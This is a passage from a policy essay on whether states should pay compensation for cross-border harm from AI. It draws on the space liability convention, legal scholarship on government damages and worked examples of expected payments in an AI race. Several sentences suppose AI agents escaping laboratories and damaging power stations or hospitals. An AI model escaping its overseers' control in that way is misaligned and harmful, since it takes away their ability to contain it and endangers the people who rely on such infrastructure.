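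The space convention looked cheap to the superpowers that negotiated it, but a similar promise to pay for harm caused by software would look expensive. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. A White House official put the damage at more than $10 billion. Russia denied responsibility and paid nothing. A finance ministry considering an uncapped promise for AI would have to start from figures like that and could not estimate an upper limit.

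Reciprocity is also weaker for AI than for space. Suppose AI accidents cause $10 billion of cross-border harm a year, American models cause 60% of it, and Americans suffer 20% of it from other countries' models. With full liability, the United States would pay $6 billion and receive $2 billion. The countries that launched spacecraft also expected to pay more than most others, but the sums were trivial. Full liability would look better to the United States if Chinese models spread further, or if the government came to fear an accident in a Chinese laboratory more than claims against American companies.

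Recent negotiations on autonomous weapons give little reason to expect states to accept a similar convention for AI. By the middle of a five-day conference in Geneva in November 2026, 98 governments supported binding rules on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference needed the consent of all 128 parties to the weapons treaty under which it met. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that the states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" with no settled legal status. These talks were about how to use the weapons, and a duty to pay for their mistakes would presumably meet at least as much resistance.

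The willing states could go ahead without the others. The preamble to the Council of Europe's AI convention says that "further instruments" may supplement it, so members could add a protocol on compensation. The protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and it would need to cover the private and military activity that the convention largely leaves out.

Even a treaty that every state signed might do harm if governments came to think that paying for damage entitled them to risk causing it. The space convention did not slow the space race, and Price-Anderson was meant to get reactors built. A state that has promised $2 billion for any accident can tell its neighbours that it has dealt with the risk. Tran mentions the danger that public backing for AI companies would set off a race to the bottom in regulation.

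The drafters could guard against this by making the ceiling depend on the state's conduct. Under the space convention, a launching state loses its only defence if its activity was unlawful. An AI treaty could similarly remove the $2 billion limit from a state that had not inspected the laboratory or required the agreed tests, so that A would owe the remaining $5 billion as well. The treaty should also say that paying does not excuse a breach of the duty to prevent harm. Druzin and colleagues argue that a state already has a duty to address threats to life in other countries from AI development on its territory.

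No amount of compensation works for the largest risks, because a promise to pay for human extinction is empty. MIRI's approach of banning the activity at least addresses the right problem, whatever its chances of success. Liability makes more sense for accidents that leave someone able to pay and someone to compensate.

That suggests a much smaller agreement than a space convention for AI. MIRI imagines the United States and China starting with a joint commitment not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could also promise to warn each other when an agent escapes, to hand over its logs, and to pay up to a fixed sum for repairs to power stations, hospitals and ports, without admitting fault. Both countries have such infrastructure and laboratories whose agents could damage it, so both would benefit from the agreement. Neither government has proposed this, and they may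 not do so until an accident convinces them that it is worthwhile.

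## Whether the prospect of paying changes a state's conduct

If the United States or China promised to pay for repairs to a foreign power station, the station's owner would benefit, but accidents would become less likely only if the people running the AI programme cared about the payment. If the treasury paid and officials carried on as before, the state would still be judgment-proof in the sense that liability would not change its conduct.

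Weil expects that liability would usually do little to change officials' conduct, even if their government waived its immunity, because he argues that they respond more to political incentives than to economic ones.

### Votes and dollars

*Making Government Pay* (2000), by the American law professor Daryl Levinson, argues that damages don't affect governments the way they affect companies. The paper is about governments that violate constitutional rights or take private property. A factory that has to pay $1,000 for its pollution will keep polluting only if the pollution earns it more than $1,000. A government's leaders want votes rather than profit, so damages matter to them only through their effect on voters.

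Rosenthal, in *A Theory of Governmental Damages Liability*, repeats one of Levinson's examples. A regulation would give six citizens $2,000 each and cost four others $4,000 each, doing $16,000 of harm for $12,000 of benefit. If the government must compensate the four in full and taxes all ten citizens $1,600 each to do it, the six still gain $400 each, so they vote for the regulation and it passes. The four now lose $1,600 each instead of $4,000, so they have less reason to fight it. Levinson concluded that compensation could even increase the number of harmful policies by weakening opposition to them.

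The example works differently if the victims live abroad. Foreigners have no vote, so if nobody compensates them, voters bear none of the harm. Compensation at least moves the cost to taxpayers, who can vote. But a majority that expects a military AI programme to protect it may think the tax is worth paying. Levinson made the same point about random police searches of young men in dangerous neighbourhoods, which could cost a city a lot in damages and still be popular.

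### Why officials might mind paying

Some of Levinson's critics defend liability on grounds other than what it costs governments. Bernard Dauenhauer and Michael Wells argue that taxpayers should pay because they elected the officials. That is a reason to compensate victims, but it doesn't show that officials will be more careful. Myriam Gilles argues that lawsuits hurt politicians by exposing misconduct. Rosenthal doubts this because the press and political opponents usually expose it first. Public outrage at the beating of Rodney King by Los Angeles police, for example, came well before any civil suit. Gilles's argument might be stronger for secret AI programmes, which reporters can't easily observe, but governments can often keep the same secrets out of court.

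Rosenthal accepts that officials care about votes and thinks this is why they dislike paying damages. Politicians win support by spending on things their supporters want, such as roads and schools, and by keeping taxes low. A judgment leaves less money for either. The plaintiff feels no gratitude, because she thinks she was owed the money. Officials should therefore be willing to spend some money to prevent accidents.

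Rosenthal was a senior lawyer for the city of Chicago when he first read Levinson. The city was clearly not indifferent to damages, since it employed risk managers and fought claims hard. He also points out that the federal government and 49 of the 50 US states have passed laws limiting their own liability, which they would have little reason to do if paying did not matter to them.

This evidence shows that governments dislike paying, but it is weaker evidence that they respond by becoming safer. They can also pay less by fighting claims and passing immunity laws, which often costs less than preventing the harm. Governments have limited their exposure to international claims too. The United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction after Nicaragua sued it, and Britain narrowed its consent after the Marshall Islands sued it. A government facing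 large claims over AI might well try to block them in similar ways before it slowed a laboratory down.

The sums may also be too small to change a state's conduct. Rosenthal reports that New York City paid about $70 million over police misconduct between 1994 and 1996. That was around 0.1% of the city's spending.

### Who gets the bill

Even if a payment hurts the government as a whole, the agency that caused the harm may not bear the cost. In the United States, most of the money comes from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation that Congress created in 1956. Before then, Congress usually had to vote money for each judgment. Congress removed the Fund's original limit of $100,000 per judgment in 1977, and the Fund now pays out billions of dollars a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Restrict Monetary Civil Settlements*. The Bureau of the Fiscal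 Service's *Judgment Fund* explains that in most cases the agency does not have to reimburse the Fund.

Suppose a court awards $2 million to the family of the man who died after an AI model sorted him wrongly at the veterans' hospital in Ohio. The Treasury would pay, and the hospital's budget would stay the same. Under the FTCA, an agency itself pays only awards of up to $2,500, such as one for a patient's broken glasses.

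The Fund gets money to victims faster, which is why Congress created it. But it also removes the need for Congress to vote on each payment, so members have fewer occasions to ask what went wrong.

Agencies must sometimes reimburse the Judgment Fund. The No FEAR Act of 2002, for example, requires this when an agency loses a discrimination or whistleblower case brought by its own staff. The agency has 45 business days after a written demand to pay or arrange to pay, and the Bureau of the Fiscal Service publishes a list of agencies that do neither. Congress could apply a similar rule to harm from AI. The watchdog group CREW wants tighter control of the Fund for a different reason, to protect Congress's power over spending. Its paper *It’s time for Congress to check the Judgment Fund’s pockets* includes the option of making agencies ask Congress for the money for every settlement, which would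 restore some publicity. Requiring them to do the same for every judgment would be impractical, since the Treasury processed more than 9,000 payments in the 2025 fiscal year.

The individuals who cause the harm rarely pay either. Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) uses records from 44 of the largest American police agencies. Between 2006 and 2011, plaintiffs in civil rights cases against those agencies received more than $730 million, and the officers paid about 0.02% of it.

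Public employees may still change their behaviour when somebody else pays. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber tested this in *Defensive Medicine* (2019), using the rule in *Feres* that stopped soldiers treated in military hospitals from suing over negligent care. Their families could sue, and everybody could sue a civilian hospital. When some base hospitals closed, patients moved from military to civilian care, which let Frakes and Gruber separate the effect of the right to sue from other differences between soldiers and their families. They found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

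The possibility of a lawsuit led government doctors to provide more treatment, even though the Treasury would have paid any award, probably because a malpractice claim can damage a doctor's professional record. But the extra treatment did not measurably improve patients' health. This suggests that the prospect of claims might lead a state AI laboratory to do more paperwork and testing without necessarily making its model safer. It is much weaker evidence of how a minister would decide whether to build the model, because a minister has no professional record of that kind to protect.

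### More care, but the same programme

In *An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law* (2006), Posner and Sykes compare a state to an employer. The law makes a company pay for harm its drivers cause because the drivers often can't pay, and because the company can train and supervise them. A state is in a similar position when its officials break international law. Holding it responsible is most useful when it can easily monitor them. For example, a government can check whether its laboratory tests AI agents on an isolated network, but it has much less control over what an officer in a remote outpost does with an agent.

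A state's nearest equivalent to shareholders is its voters, who can remove a government only at elections, when a foreign claim may be a low priority. Posner and Sykes nonetheless expect liability to have some effect. Like Rosenthal, they argue that it takes money from things that win votes, and they add that the political damage is greater when the money goes to foreigners. They admit that they know of no empirical studies showing that agencies try to minimise liability costs as a firm would, and call the idea "an optimistic conjecture".

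Liability encourages firms to take care, and it also raises their costs and prices, so dangerous businesses shrink. Posner and Sykes doubt that it makes governments do less, because governments don't sell most of their services and interest groups largely decide how much a government does. They expect responsibility to make an army take the rules of war more seriously, but seldom to affect whether a state goes to war or how many troops it sends. Rosenthal noticed something similar in Chicago, where lawyers on his staff would argue in draft briefs that liability might force the city to cut its police or fire services. He would delete the argument, because no politician would ever propose such cuts.

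This weakens the case for making states liable without fault. In Shavell's model, the advantage of such liability is that it makes an injurer consider whether the activity is worth the risk. If governments rarely consider that, most of the advantage is lost, though victims would still not have to prove carelessness.

Crootof is more hopeful. She thinks autonomous weapons are too useful to ban, and that tort law suits activities that are valuable but dangerous. Her proposal would also make the state pay damages, which it can usually afford and a soldier or programmer could not. She predicts that strict liability would lead states to secure their weapons better. On Posner and Sykes's analysis, states would be more likely to do that than to deploy fewer weapons.

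Some governments may respond too strongly to the prospect of paying. Serkin (2006) argues that local governments are risk averse, so the prospect of one large judgment may stop them from doing useful things. He would reduce the compensation they owe for taking property. A small country hosting a foreign company's data centre might be similarly cautious. The United States or China has less to fear from any single award because it could borrow to cover all but the very largest.

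### A firm and a state with the same expected bill

Suppose an AI project has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm abroad. The expected harm is $2 billion a year. If a firm with $100 billion in assets runs the project, it can lose only what it has, so its expected payment is $100 million a year.

Suppose a state runs the same project and could pay the full $2 trillion. The victims have a 20% chance of finding a court or commission that can hear the claim and, if they find one, a 50% chance of winning. If they win, the state pays half the award. On average, the state would therefore pay 5% of the damages, so its expected payment is also $100 million a year. On these figures, the threat of damages restrains the state no more than the firm, even though the state is much richer.

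The table shows what happens if reforms improve the victims' chances. Like the space convention, the treaty in the sixth row guarantees a commission and removes the need to prove fault, but it cannot compel full payment.

| Reform | Chance of a forum | Chance of winning | Share of award paid | Expected payment a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 50% | $100 million |
| Victims always win | 20% | 100% | 50% | $200 million |
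| The state pays in full | 20% | 50% | 100% | $200 million |
| Victims always win and the state pays in full | 20% | 100% | 100% | $400 million |
| Victims always have a forum | 100% | 50% | 50% | $500 million |
| A treaty like the space convention | 100% | 80% | 50% | $800 million |
| All three obstacles removed | 100% | 100% | 100% | $2 billion |

Guaranteeing a forum does more than the other two reforms combined, because finding a forum is the biggest obstacle in this example. (If victims could always sue but won only one case in ten, the rules on proof would matter most.) But a guaranteed forum may not be enough. Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million a year and halves the chance of the accident. It prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so the state ought to buy it. With only a guaranteed forum, the safeguard saves the state $250 million, which is less than its cost. Under the treaty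 it saves $400 million, so the state buys it.

The state looks worse compared with the firm if the accident is smaller. If the harm is $50 billion, the firm can pay all of it and expects to pay $50 million a year. The state still expects to pay 5% of that, or $2.5 million a year.

One theoretical remedy is to multiply the damages. Posner and Sykes note that if victims can trace a harm to the company responsible only half the time, courts should double the award so that the company pays the right amount on average. A state that expects to pay 5% of the harm would need to face awards of twenty times the harm, or $40 trillion in this example, which is more than the United States produces in a year. International tribunals don't multiply damages, and a state facing such an award would be even less likely to accept a forum's jurisdiction or pay.

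All these figures assume that officials care as much about a dollar the treasury pays as about a dollar from their own budget. If they give it only a tenth of the weight, the state's $100 million affects their decisions like $10 million. Charging the agency instead of the Judgment Fund would fix this for ordinary accidents, but not for the $2 trillion accident. An agency with a $50 billion budget can't lose more than that, so with a 10% chance that victims find a forum and win, its expected payment is only $5 million a year. Like Shavell's firm, the agency can't pay for all the harm it might cause, and the reform would halve the incentive to take care, from $10 million to $5 million.

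### What a race adds

A government racing a rival also considers the cost of losing. Suppose the race will be over within a year, the government values winning at $500 billion, and it has a 50% chance of winning. The safeguard would delay its project and cut that chance to 49%, costing it $5 billion in expected value on top of the $300 million. Even a state certain to pay for all the harm it causes would save only $1 billion by adopting the safeguard, which is too little to justify adopting it. Much of the $500 billion may also come at the rival's expense, in which case the world gains far less from the victory than the winner does.

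The calculation changes if the rival adopts the same safeguard. Both projects slow down equally, the odds stay at 50%, and each government pays $300 million to save $1 billion. But this works only if both states are bound and both expect to pay for most of the harm they cause. If each expects to pay for only 5% of it, as in the example today, the safeguard saves each of them $50 million, and neither would buy it even if the other did. If only one state accepts liability, it pays for its own accidents, gets nothing for its rival's, and may fall behind.

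Secrecy weakens the financial incentive to prevent harm. If keeping the project's logs secret cuts the victims' chance of winning from 50% to 10%, the government's expected payment drops from $100 million to $20 million. Secrecy also makes an agreement between rivals harder to trust, because neither can see whether the other has adopted the safeguard.

A state that wins the AI race might be powerful enough to refuse to pay compensation. A government that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage may therefore assume that nobody could make it pay if its project succeeds. It would then fear liability only if the project fails.

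Liability doesn't cover the harm caused by the AI race itself. Weil gives the example of a company that releases information about its model, which helps slower laboratories catch up and makes the leaders hurry. He thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold that company liable for the consequences. Similarly, a government that announces a crash AI programme owes nothing if its rival skips safety tests to keep up and then has an accident.

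### Elections, reputation and retaliation

Governments restrain themselves for reasons other than damages. Rosenthal thinks ordinary politics often makes officials careful enough, which is why he accepts immunity for most policy decisions. That argument holds only when the people harmed can vote. Posner and Sykes observe that foreigners usually can't take part in a state's politics, so they may need an international remedy where citizens don't. Elections should do more to stop a laboratory from causing a blackout in its own country's capital than in a foreign one.

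Reputation works better across borders. A government that breaks its obligations finds it harder to get others to sign new agreements, and most governments usually want something from others. Foreign states can also impose trade sanctions aimed at politically influential groups. If the European Union responded to an accident by barring American AI services from its hospitals, the companies providing them would have a strong reason to press the US government to settle. A threat like that may influence officials more than a larger payment from the treasury would.

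These pressures depend on someone inside the state who can restrain its leaders. Posner and Sykes think an authoritarian government may be better than a democracy at disciplining its own officials, if its leaders want to. China's leaders could probably shut down a careless laboratory quickly. But if the leaders decide to take the risk, nobody above them can object. An American president who does not care about re-election or the party's future presents a milder version of the same problem. Posner and Sykes suggest that the prospect of state responsibility could lead a democracy to limit its leaders' powers in advance, for example by requiring a legislative vote. Congress could require one before the government deployed an especially dangerous AI system. Weil suggests "law-following AI", meaning systems designed to obey the law even when an official tells them not to. A government would have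 to be willing to limit itself to adopt either measure.

Governments are more willing to accept limits when their rivals accept them too. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the open air. No court had ordered it, and the Marshall Islands settlement was still more than twenty years away. Fallout was landing on their own citizens, and each side could detect the other's open-air tests from a distance. They could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty left those tests out and they continued. A careless test of an AI agent is closer to an underground nuclear test, since other governments would probably not know about it unless the agent got out.
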